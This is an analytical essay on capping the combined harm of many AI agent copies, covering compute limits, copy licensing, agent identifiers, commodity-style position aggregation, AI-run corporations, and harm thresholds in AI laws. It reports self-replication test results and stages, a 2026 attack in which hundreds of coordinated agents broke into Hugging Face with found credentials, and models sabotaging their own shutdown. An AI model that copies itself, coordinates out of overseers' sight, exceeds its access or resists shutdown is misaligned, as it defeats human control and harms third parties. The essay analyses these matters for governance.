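The main objection to relying on a low ceiling is that it prevents useful work as well as harm, because it limits a hospital's agents and a swindler's agents alike. If one task in a million is harmful, halving the number of chips gives up half of the useful work to prevent, at best, half of the harm. It might prevent less than half, since the swindler may be willing to pay more for the remaining chips. A second objection is political, because whoever issues the licences could switch off another country's computers. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist this.

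A limit on computing power caps the total computation agents can do, rather than the total harm. It resembles the limit on a person's working hours, except that the amount an agent can do in an hour keeps rising.

### Counting copies

A company that keeps a model's weights private can count the running copies, because they all run on machines it owns or rents. It could enforce a licence for 10,000 copies by refusing to start another, and it can stop them all at once. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a case in which the US government ordered Anthropic, on 12 June 2026, to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It restored access in stages, ending on 1 July. The withdrawal shows that a provider can end all access to a hosted model, but that this can be a crude measure, since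 many people who had done nothing wrong also lost access.

Licensing a fixed number of copies would be less drastic, but the licence has to count running copies rather than files, and it also has to limit how fast they run. If each of 10,000 copies becomes twice as fast, they can do as much as 20,000 did before. With people, limiting the number also limited the total work, so an employer who hired ten clerks knew roughly how much they could do.

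A developer can't enforce a copy limit on a model once its weights are published. Anyone with suitable chips can run as many instances as the chips allow, and the developer can't tell. Ansari notes that anyone can also remove or forge the data recording where the weights came from. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the best open models four to eight months behind the best private ones in 2025. If that gap persists, a copy limit on one of the best private models will work for less than a year before an open model offers the same abilities without a limit.

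Agents might also exceed a copy limit while doing ordinary work. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) describes a test in which agents look after an online service and have access to the systems that run it. An agent can respond to heavy demand by starting replicas of itself. An operator can prevent this on machines it controls by requiring permission for every new instance, but it can't enforce that requirement on other people's machines.

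### Can a model copy itself elsewhere?

In an early test, researchers at Fudan University in China gave two models with published weights suitable tools and told them to copy themselves. According to BGR's *AI can now replicate itself*, in 10 trials one model produced a working copy 50 per cent of the time and the other 90 per cent. The test showed that the models could carry out the technical steps, but not that they would try to without being told, or that they could break into anything.

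The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* divides self-replication into four parts: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing the model on new machines, and keeping access to them. It has 20 evaluations with 86 tasks, and uses simulated banks and cloud companies where possible. In the first results, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding within ten attempts on 15 of the 20 evaluations, but every model failed the kind of identity check that banks use.

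The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time on 11 of these evaluations, and by the summer of 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 per cent of the time. The UK AI Security Institute still thought that models were unlikely to replicate in real conditions, because the tasks were simplified and a real agent would have to complete several of them in sequence undetected. Models were best at obtaining money and computing power, and much weaker at installing themselves on a computer and staying there. The Institute had no evidence that any model had tried to replicate spontaneously.

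An agent can be likely to succeed at each stage of a task but unlikely to complete the whole sequence. If it had to get through four independent stages and succeeded at each 60 per cent of the time, it would get through all four only about 13 per cent of the time.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent could both break into another computer on a test network and set up a working copy of a model there, together with the software and instructions that made it an agent. Qwen3.5-122B, an open model, succeeded in 6 to 19 per cent of attempts, depending on the weakness it had to exploit. The smaller Qwen3.6-27B reached 33 per cent. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 reached 81 per cent when copying the Qwen weights, compared with 6 per cent for the older Opus 4.

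Opus 4.6 did not copy itself in these tests, since Anthropic keeps its weights private. But a hosted model that somebody counts could evidently start copies of an open model that nobody counts. The new copy can then attack another computer, though it would succeed at Qwen's rate and not at Opus's. Whether the copies multiply depends on a simple product:

new copies per copy = attempts before somebody removes it × chance that an attempt succeeds

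The number of copies tends to grow if each copy makes, on average, more than one successful copy of itself. At a 33 per cent success rate, this takes more than three attempts per copy, and at 6 per cent it takes about 17.

Success rates would probably be lower in the real world, because Air and colleagues deliberately put weaknesses in the computers they tested. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly". He also said that sending 100 gigabytes across a company's network for every new copy would be very noticeable.

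That second objection is weaker for small models. In October 2026 Anthropic reported experiments with internet-connected household devices, such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes, which tend to have poor security. Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* reports that a model with nine billion weights, which would take up about 18 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, ran on eight of the nine types of hardware tested. KSL's *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centers, Anthropic warns* adds that models with fewer than 30 billion weights could do the separate steps of self-replication but struggled with the whole sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the sequence in simplified tests with some of the security removed.

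Anthropic expects small models to manage the whole sequence by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the same rate. This is an extrapolation, and Gulf News reports that the company has not shown a model spreading by itself across real household devices. The number of such copies might take days to double. If it took four days, one copy would become about a thousand in 40 days. No central switch would stop them, and a meter on data-centre chips would not count them. But they would be small models on slow hardware, so a ceiling on advanced chips would still limit how much the most capable models could do.

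### When an instance ends

The operator of a hosted model can easily end each instance after an hour or a day. By itself, this limits only each individual agent, because a successor can continue the work, as one did for the founder of the OpenAI agents' message board.

For a lifespan to mean what it means for a person, more would have to end than the instance:

| What carries the work on | When a person dies | When an instance ends | What would end it for an agent |
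|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the job | Only written records and what others know survive | Survives in notes and messages | Erasing them, including other agents' copies |
| Skill | Lost, and a successor needs years to learn it | Survives complete in the weights | Deleting every copy of the weights |
| Logins and permissions | Survive until an employer or bank closes them | Survive until somebody cancels them | Making them expire with the instance |
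| Helpers and running programs | Carry on | Carry on | Stopping them as well |

Logins are the easiest to handle, since the system that issued them can make them expire whether or not the agent cooperates. Notes are harder, because agents may leave them in places the operator hasn't thought of, as OpenAI's agents did. Erasing everything would also destroy the kind of evidence investigators relied on after the Hugging Face attack. An operator can avoid this by moving old records to where investigators, but not new agents, can read them. Perez examined forty sets of AI rules and found no full explanation in any of them of what an operator must preserve when it stops a system.

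Deleting the weights would come closest to a death, but it would also end the useful work of every other instance, and it is impossible once people outside the company have copies. It might not be enough either, because a developer could train the same bad habits, such as using improvised channels, into the next model. If the operator erases only the notes and logins, the successor keeps all the skills and just needs somebody to explain the job. Erasing the notes would most disrupt work that depends on a long memory. For example, an agent that has followed a patient's treatment for months would have to start again.

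One advantage of expiry over an off-switch is that nobody has to decide to use it. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents in which AI did harm, and found that nobody had stopped the system in roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 that remained after screening. This suggests that people often fail to stop a harmful system, although in some cases the harm may have been over before anyone could act. If an agent's permission to run lapses every day, a person has to renew it to keep the agent going. Useful agents will then also stop whenever that person forgets, and the lapse achieves nothing if the person renews the permission without checking the agent.

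### Computers that die with what they have learned

Copying weights works because manufacturers make digital chips behave identically. In 2022 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton suggested giving up this uniformity to save energy, and called the result mortal computation. What such a machine learns would be useful only on its own hardware. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) quotes him as saying that "it dies with the hardware". He called ordinary software immortal because another machine can always run the same program or weights.

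An analogue device can multiply two numbers by applying a voltage to a resistor, since the current that flows is the voltage times the resistor's conductance. Currents that meet in one wire add up. Doing arithmetic this way can take much less energy than using digital circuits. But factories can't make two such devices exactly alike, so each one adjusts to its own irregularities as it learns, for example by using a higher setting where a resistor lets through too little current. On a second device, the same settings would correct for the wrong faults. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) describes mortality as the trade-off for this energy efficiency.

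Researchers have built small learning systems out of many materials. *Beyond Silicon* (2026) surveys devices that compute with chemical reactions, living cells, unusual electronics, light, moving parts and fluids. The successful devices rely on methods that still work when the components are noisy and uncertain.

Backpropagation, the usual way of training a model, needs an accurate description of the calculation it is correcting, which an irregular analogue device doesn't provide. Hinton proposed a different method and tested it on small problems, using ordinary digital computers. It was somewhat slower than backpropagation and, on several problems, performed slightly worse on new examples. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) argues that part of backpropagation's success comes from today's chips, which suit its large, regular calculations, and that learning rules closer to the brain's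 typically use those chips less efficiently. Some of the loss might therefore disappear on hardware made for the purpose. No published mortal system comes near a leading language model, so the loss at that scale is unknown. *Mortal Computation* (2023), however, argues that AI as general as human intelligence may even require this approach.

If mortal computation worked, it would restore two human limits almost exactly. A machine's skill would be lost when the machine broke, and every new machine would need its own training. If a mortal machine needed as much training relative to its running costs as the largest Llama 3.1 model did, training a second one would cost as much as running the first for about 30,000 years. Starting another instance of Llama, which needs no new training, costs almost nothing.

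A mortal machine would still lack the other human limits. It wouldn't need sleep, and it could connect to a thousand systems at once. A rich enough company could also build a million of these machines and train them in parallel, so money rather than the design would limit the total harm.

A mortal machine's knowledge could also be copied through its answers. Hinton expected such machines to pass on knowledge by distillation, in which a student learns to give the same answers as a teacher. Somebody who collected enough of the machine's answers could train an ordinary digital model to imitate it, and then copy that model a million times. As with a person whom a model learns to imitate, having only one body wouldn't limit the number of imitators.

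Users would give up a lot for this protection. They couldn't back up a machine that had spent years learning a hospital's routines, and a developer couldn't correct a shared mistake by sending every machine the same new weights. Mortal machines would also limit only the people who chose to use them. A swindler could keep using the copyable models that companies have already published.

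## Whose agents should be counted together?

A shared budget covers one tree of agents, and a ceiling on copies covers the machines that one company controls. The group that a limit covers determines which harms count towards the same total. If the refund clerk's thousand copies all work for one shop, the shop can see that it might lose $40 million in a day. If they work for a thousand shops that rent the same model, the total is still $40 million, but no shop sees more than $40,000 of it.

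### Five groups and one attack

One could count agents together if they work on the same task, serve the same principal, run on the same model, run on models from the same developer, or act in concert, no matter who runs them. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a good test case because it involved about 700 agents, two models and one company.

| Group | What a limit would have covered in July 2026 | What it would have missed or swept in |
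|---|---|---|
| Instances on one task | Agents with the same test problem, such as the message board's founder and its successor | Missed the co-operation between agents with different problems |
| All agents of one principal | All 700 attackers | Swept in tens of thousands of OpenAI's agents that took no part |
| All instances of one model | About 665 attackers that ran on the research model | Missed about 35 that ran on GPT-5.6 Sol |
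| All models of one developer | All 700 attackers | Swept in the agents of OpenAI's customers as well |
| Agents acting in concert | All 700 attackers, once somebody had recognised the group | Missed whatever they did before that |

Counting by task would have failed because OpenAI had defined each task narrowly. It could have treated the entire test as one task, but the group would then have included tens of thousands of agents.

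A limit on a very large group also has to be loose. Suppose 35,000 agents each need 100 units of some budget for their ordinary work, so the operator allows 3.5 million units in total. If 700 of them go wrong and spend first, each can use 5,000 units, or fifty times its normal share, before the group reaches its limit. (The numbers are invented.)

OpenAI was both the developer and the principal in July, but the two are usually separate. A developer may serve millions of customers, and if they all shared one allowance, a swindler could use it up and a hospital's agents would have to stop. Giving each customer a separate allowance would avoid this, though a swindler may then pose as several customers.

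Counting all instances of one model together is the right approach for finding and fixing a shared flaw, since the flaw is in the weights they share. It is a poor way to limit a joint attack, because agents running on different models can work together.

Grouping agents by whether they act together matches the harm most closely, but somebody has to notice the coordination. OpenAI's staff had reason to treat the agents as a group well before the attack, because they already knew that agents in the test were leaving one another messages.

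An operator can count agents in more than one group. It could set a low limit for each task and a higher one for all its agents, and require every action to fit within both. It could also add a limit for any agents it finds working together.

### How commodity markets add up positions

American commodity regulators have long combined several of these tests. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) limits how many contracts one trader may hold in certain commodities, partly to stop anyone from cornering a market. A trader could avoid such a limit by spreading the contracts over several accounts, so the CFTC also needs a rule about which accounts to count together.

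Under the policy the CFTC describes, a person generally has to add up all positions whose trading they control and all positions in accounts where they own 10 per cent or more. They also have to include the positions of anyone they are acting with under an "express or implied agreement or understanding".

Suppose the limit is 1,000 contracts. A trader holds 600 herself, decides the trades in her brother's account, which holds 250, and owns 10 per cent of a company that holds 200. All 200 of the company's contracts count towards her total, even though she owns only a tenth of the company, so her total is 1,050 and she is over the limit. If she owned 9 per cent and had no control over the company's trading and no agreement with it, none of its contracts would count, and her total would be 850.

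The agreement test can apply to people who own no part of one another's accounts. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Aggregation of positions* (2003) applied the limits to people acting under an agreement as if "a single individual" held all their positions. An unwritten, implied agreement was enough.

A later version of the rule also covers "substantially identical" trading, according to The Hedge Fund Journal's *Recent CFTC Rule Changes*. Someone who holds positions through several funds that follow the same strategy has to add those positions together. This is the closest the rule comes to counting copies, but it applies only when one person has a stake in all the funds, so two strangers who happen to trade alike are still counted separately.

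According to a CFTC letter, an owner with 10 per cent or more of another business is generally exempt from adding in that business's positions if the owner notifies the regulator and meets certain conditions, mainly that the two trade independently. An owner who files the notice late doesn't break the rule if they file it within five business days of when they knew, or should have known, that it was late. The exchange operator CME Group, in *Position Limits*, describes the same tests of control and 10 per cent ownership for the limits on its own markets.

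Applied to AI agents, the control test would have put all of OpenAI's agents in one group from launch. The agreement test would have added any other company's agents that joined the message board. The exemption suggests that an operator could give isolated agents separate limits, but only while they remained isolated. The grace period would have to be much shorter, because five business days from the board's first request for help on 8 July would have ended on 15 July, two days after Hugging Face locked out the last of the agents.

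Position limits work because every contract is in an account with a named holder and one wheat contract is much like another. They also cap what a group holds at one time, so a trader over the limit can sell to get back under it. The harm agents do is harder to measure and often impossible to undo, and an agent may not have a named holder unless somebody gives it an identifier that leads to one.

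### Names for agents

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving each instance, such as one chat session, an identifier linked to information that anyone dealing with the instance can look up. Chan and colleagues compare this to aircraft identifiers, which pick out one Boeing 747 and can also lead to information about others of the same type. If each agent's identifier led to its model and its principal, investigators could count incidents by model or by principal. Chan and colleagues think identifiers are most warranted where AI systems could have a large impact, for example when they make payments or contact people.

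*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which tell instances apart within one domain, from global identifiers, which work anywhere on the internet. A company can total the actions of its own agents with local identifiers. Counting agents from several companies together would require global identifiers, preferably ones that map to the local identifiers so that an agent's home domain can confirm that the agent exists.

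Neither kind would have helped Hugging Face much in July. A shop or a bank can refuse to deal with an agent that doesn't identify itself, but OpenAI's agents broke in with credentials they had found, and an intruder has no reason to give its real identifier.

### Thin and thick identity

In *How to Count AIs* (2026), Arbel and colleagues argue that the law needs two kinds of identity for AI agents. Thin identity ties each action to a human principal, much as banks have to know who their customers are. Thick identity sorts the agents into lasting units, each with its own coherent goals.

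Arbel and colleagues think thin identity is insufficient because people can't foresee or watch everything their agents do. If a shop employee attacks someone, the law can punish the employee as well as the shop, which is useful because only the employee may have known the attack was coming. They want the law to be able to penalise an AI agent in a similar way, by taking away money and computing power it needs for its goals.

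The penalty works only if it falls on the right agent. Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty, and suppose that Anna gets the blame whenever either does wrong. If Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. If instead each twin is satisfied as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will gladly take the punishment while Betty carries on, so the law has to penalise both.

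The July agents resembled both pairs of twins in some ways. Each had its own score to win, and some needed persuading before they would risk it, which suggests they were separate agents. But others gave up their own runs so that the group could learn something. Even with most of the transcripts available, it's unclear whether to count them as 700 agents or one.

Some evidence suggests that models distinguish between losing one copy and losing all of them. In tests by Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that already resisted shutdown did so more often when the instructions said that the computer held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues, who cite these tests, take this as a sign that at least some models extend their concern for themselves to their copies. This is a weak basis for deciding which agents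 form a unit, since it depends on how a few models reacted to one sentence in their instructions.

### Companies run by AIs

Arbel and colleagues propose a way to group agents without first working out their goals. Their "A-corp", short for algorithmic corporation, is a company that identifiable people own and AIs run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued.

An A-corp's AI manager would hold a secret key, and the law would recognise an action as the company's only if it carried a valid digital signature. The manager could also give other agents tokens with limited powers. One agent might be allowed to inspect network settings but not change them, while another could spend up to $100. A public registry would list each A-corp's owners and the public keys for checking its signatures. A bank could then verify an agent's authority in milliseconds, and an investigator could trace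 a signed action back through the tokens to the company and its owners.

Arbel and colleagues expect thick identity to emerge from this arrangement, because agents need money and computing power whatever their goals. A manager that gave broad powers to an agent with different goals could lose the company's assets, so it would share those powers only with agents it trusted. Managers that chose badly would run out of money, and their companies would disappear. The agents in a surviving A-corp would then behave more or less as one agent, and the law could treat them as one.

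All the agents that draw on the same assets are therefore another group that could be counted together. So far this is only a theory. Arbel and colleagues offer sceptics an online simulation of how language models respond to changing legal penalties, but the registry that A-corps would need doesn't exist yet.

### Does an A-corp limit total harm?

An A-corp would limit what its agents could spend, because its assets work like a shared budget. Seventeen copies of a manager can't spend more than the company owns or can borrow. But spending limits harm only loosely, and the penalty for harm has a ceiling of its own:

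the A-corp's loss = the smaller of the harm it must pay for and its assets

Suppose an A-corp with $100,000 is considering a shortcut that would earn it $20,000 but has a one-in-ten chance of causing $10 million of damage. The expected damage is $1 million. But the company can lose at most $100,000, so its expected loss is only $10,000, and the shortcut looks profitable. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

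Arbel and colleagues favour limited liability, under which owners normally lose only what they invested in the company. They argue that this would encourage people to use A-corps, and that punishing owners who couldn't have prevented the harm achieves little. Courts could still make owners pay in some cases, such as when the company is a cover for fraud. If experience showed that owners should bear more of the cost, the law could make them fully liable. Full liability couldn't reverse a death, but it would improve deterrence up to the limit of the owner's wealth.

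Owners could also divide their agents among many A-corps. Arbel and colleagues answer in a footnote that each new company would cost money to register and fund, and that AT&T hasn't set up millions of subsidiaries to talk to its customers. That is a fair point about ordinary business, but owners do split companies to limit their liability. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), which Arbel and colleagues cite on the limits of limited liability, a man had divided a New York taxi fleet among ten companies with two cabs each. After one of the cabs injured a pedestrian, the state's highest court held that this arrangement was not by itself enough to make him personally liable. A regulator could use the public registry to count all A-corps with the same owner together, as the CFTC does with trading accounts, but the proposal relies on the cost of new companies and on the courts.

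Unsigned actions are a more serious gap. An action legally counts as an A-corp's only if it carries a valid signature, and an agent that breaks into a server with somebody else's password doesn't sign the break-in. Arbel and colleagues want the law eventually to require agents that deal with the public to register, and to penalise businesses that don't check their registration. They also expect unregistered agents to have trouble buying computing power, since sellers would prefer customers they can sue. These measures might stop a stray agent from renting chips, but the July agents didn't need to rent any because OpenAI supplied them.

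A-corps would therefore deter some harm and make it easier to compensate victims, but they wouldn't put a ceiling on the total.

Arbel and colleagues reply to three general objections, one of which is that they treat software as if it had human feelings. They answer that penalties require only that an agent act as though it pursues goals, not that it fear or want anything. The July attack partly supports this answer, since hundreds of agents went to great lengths to get past a check that apparently did not exist. But it also suggests that agents respond to the penalties they believe in, and may do so by trying to defeat the enforcer.

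Another objection is that an AI might behave well until it had enough power to do as it liked, and that an A-corp would help it gather that power. Arbel and colleagues reply that A-corps would make AIs' wealth visible, so that courts could confiscate it, and would give AIs something to lose by misbehaving. They add that other A-corps that profited from trade would have a reason to help stop a rogue one. This last argument is weaker if copies of a few models run most A-corps, because the copies might go wrong together. Arbel and colleagues suggest that voters could require more varied training to prevent this. They also list "catastrophic one-shot harms" among the concerns they will address but don't discuss them separately, and confiscation can't prevent a harm that needs only one attempt.

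The third objection is that A-corps could own much of the economy. Arbel and colleagues reply that the profits from automation might otherwise go to a few AI companies, and that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money. People would also keep the right to vote and could ban AIs from critical industries. Such bans could limit some kinds of harm directly, if governments enforced them in time.

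### How AI laws count harm

Besides choosing a group, somebody has to decide which harms to add up. The main AI laws define how serious a risk must be before certain duties apply to a developer, but they don't cap total harm.

California's SB 53, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to publish how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious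 crime such as murder or theft.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has almost the same definition. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) quotes the final wording, which uses the same thresholds of more than 50 people or $1 billion and the same phrase about a single incident. The earlier version, which the governor signed in December 2025, set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 people or $1 billion, and its definition as summarised in Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* doesn't mention a single incident. The March 2026 amendment thus lowered the threshold for the number of victims but seems to have added the requirement that the harm come from a single incident.

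Suppose agents running on one model steal $2,000 from each of a million people in separate frauds over a year. The total is $2 billion, twice the threshold, but each fraud is far below it. A model that contributed to one death a week would contribute to 52 a year, but neither law would count them as a catastrophe.

The outcome might depend on what counts as one incident, which SB 53 doesn't define. Hundreds of agents breaking into one company would presumably count as a single incident, so the law can add up harm across instances that act together. A court might also treat a faulty update that caused a million thefts in an afternoon as one incident. A million frauds with different victims, methods and dates would be harder to treat that way.

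SB 53 doesn't add up harm across incidents, though it does add up revenue and computing power. A developer counts as large if it and its affiliates, which include any company under common control, together had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. The computing power used to train a model includes later rounds of training as well as the first.

SB 53 does require developers to report some smaller harms. If a developer loses control of a frontier model and this causes even one death or injury, the developer must tell the state within 15 days of discovering the incident. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report with aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. The million frauds would probably not appear in it, because the law doesn't require a developer to report a theft of $2,000.

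The European Union's AI Act (2024) takes a broader approach. Article 3 defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models. The risk must significantly affect the EU market, either through the models' reach or through negative effects on such things as public health, safety or fundamental rights, and it must be able to "be propagated at scale across the value chain". The definition doesn't require a single incident or set a minimum number of victims. When the European Commission decides whether to classify a model as having systemic risk, it can also consider how many people and businesses use the model.

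The EU's law is therefore the only one of the three whose definition can clearly include a million small frauds. But it sets no threshold for the number of frauds, so a regulator and a developer could disagree about whether the total was significant. Developers of models in this category must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents, but no fixed amount of harm automatically stops a model.

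There is a reasonable case for the single-incident rule. A product that a billion people use will play some part in many deaths each year, even if it prevents far more deaths than it contributes to. If legislators removed the single-incident requirement from SB 53, almost any popular model might count as a catastrophic risk, and the category would no longer separate dangerous models from widely used ones. A yearly total would need a comparison, such as the harm per million tasks or the harm that people doing the same work would cause. It would also need reports of incidents too small to be covered by the current rules.

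### Harm that nobody can total

Suppose that ten thousand strangers each run a published model on their own computers, and each uses it for a hundred frauds of $2,000. Their victims lose $2 billion in total, but each fraudster takes only $200,000 and has no agreement with the others. Under the CFTC's tests they would count as ten thousand separate people, as they would in a registry of A-corps, if any of them registered. The developer can't count the frauds either, because it doesn't know who is running the model.

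If the strangers use models from twenty different developers, counting each model's harm perfectly would still give twenty smaller totals. A trick that works on one model may also work on many others, and a limit on each developer wouldn't limit the combined harm.

Sometimes the party receiving the agents' actions can add them up. A bank that caps total withdrawals doesn't need to know who made any of the agents. A card network or a telephone company can set a similar cap on whatever passes through its systems. This groups together everything that reaches one target or gateway, which is a useful addition to grouping by who is acting.

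The fraud victims share no such gateway. Some pay by card, some by bank transfer and some in cash, and many never report the loss. Police statistics may show months later that fraud has risen, but they are unlikely to show which models the swindlers used. Governments have capped the combined pollution of many independent power stations by dividing a fixed total into permits. They could do so because a power station is large, stays in one place and has a chimney where an inspector can measure emissions, none of which is true of a model on a home computer.

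A model that copied itself onto other people's devices might not even have a principal. Arbel and colleagues compare escaped weights that have no resources to DNA in a test tube, because the weights can do nothing until somebody runs them. But a small model on a hijacked television box wouldn't have to buy computing power, and the box's registered owner would be a householder who didn't know the model was there.
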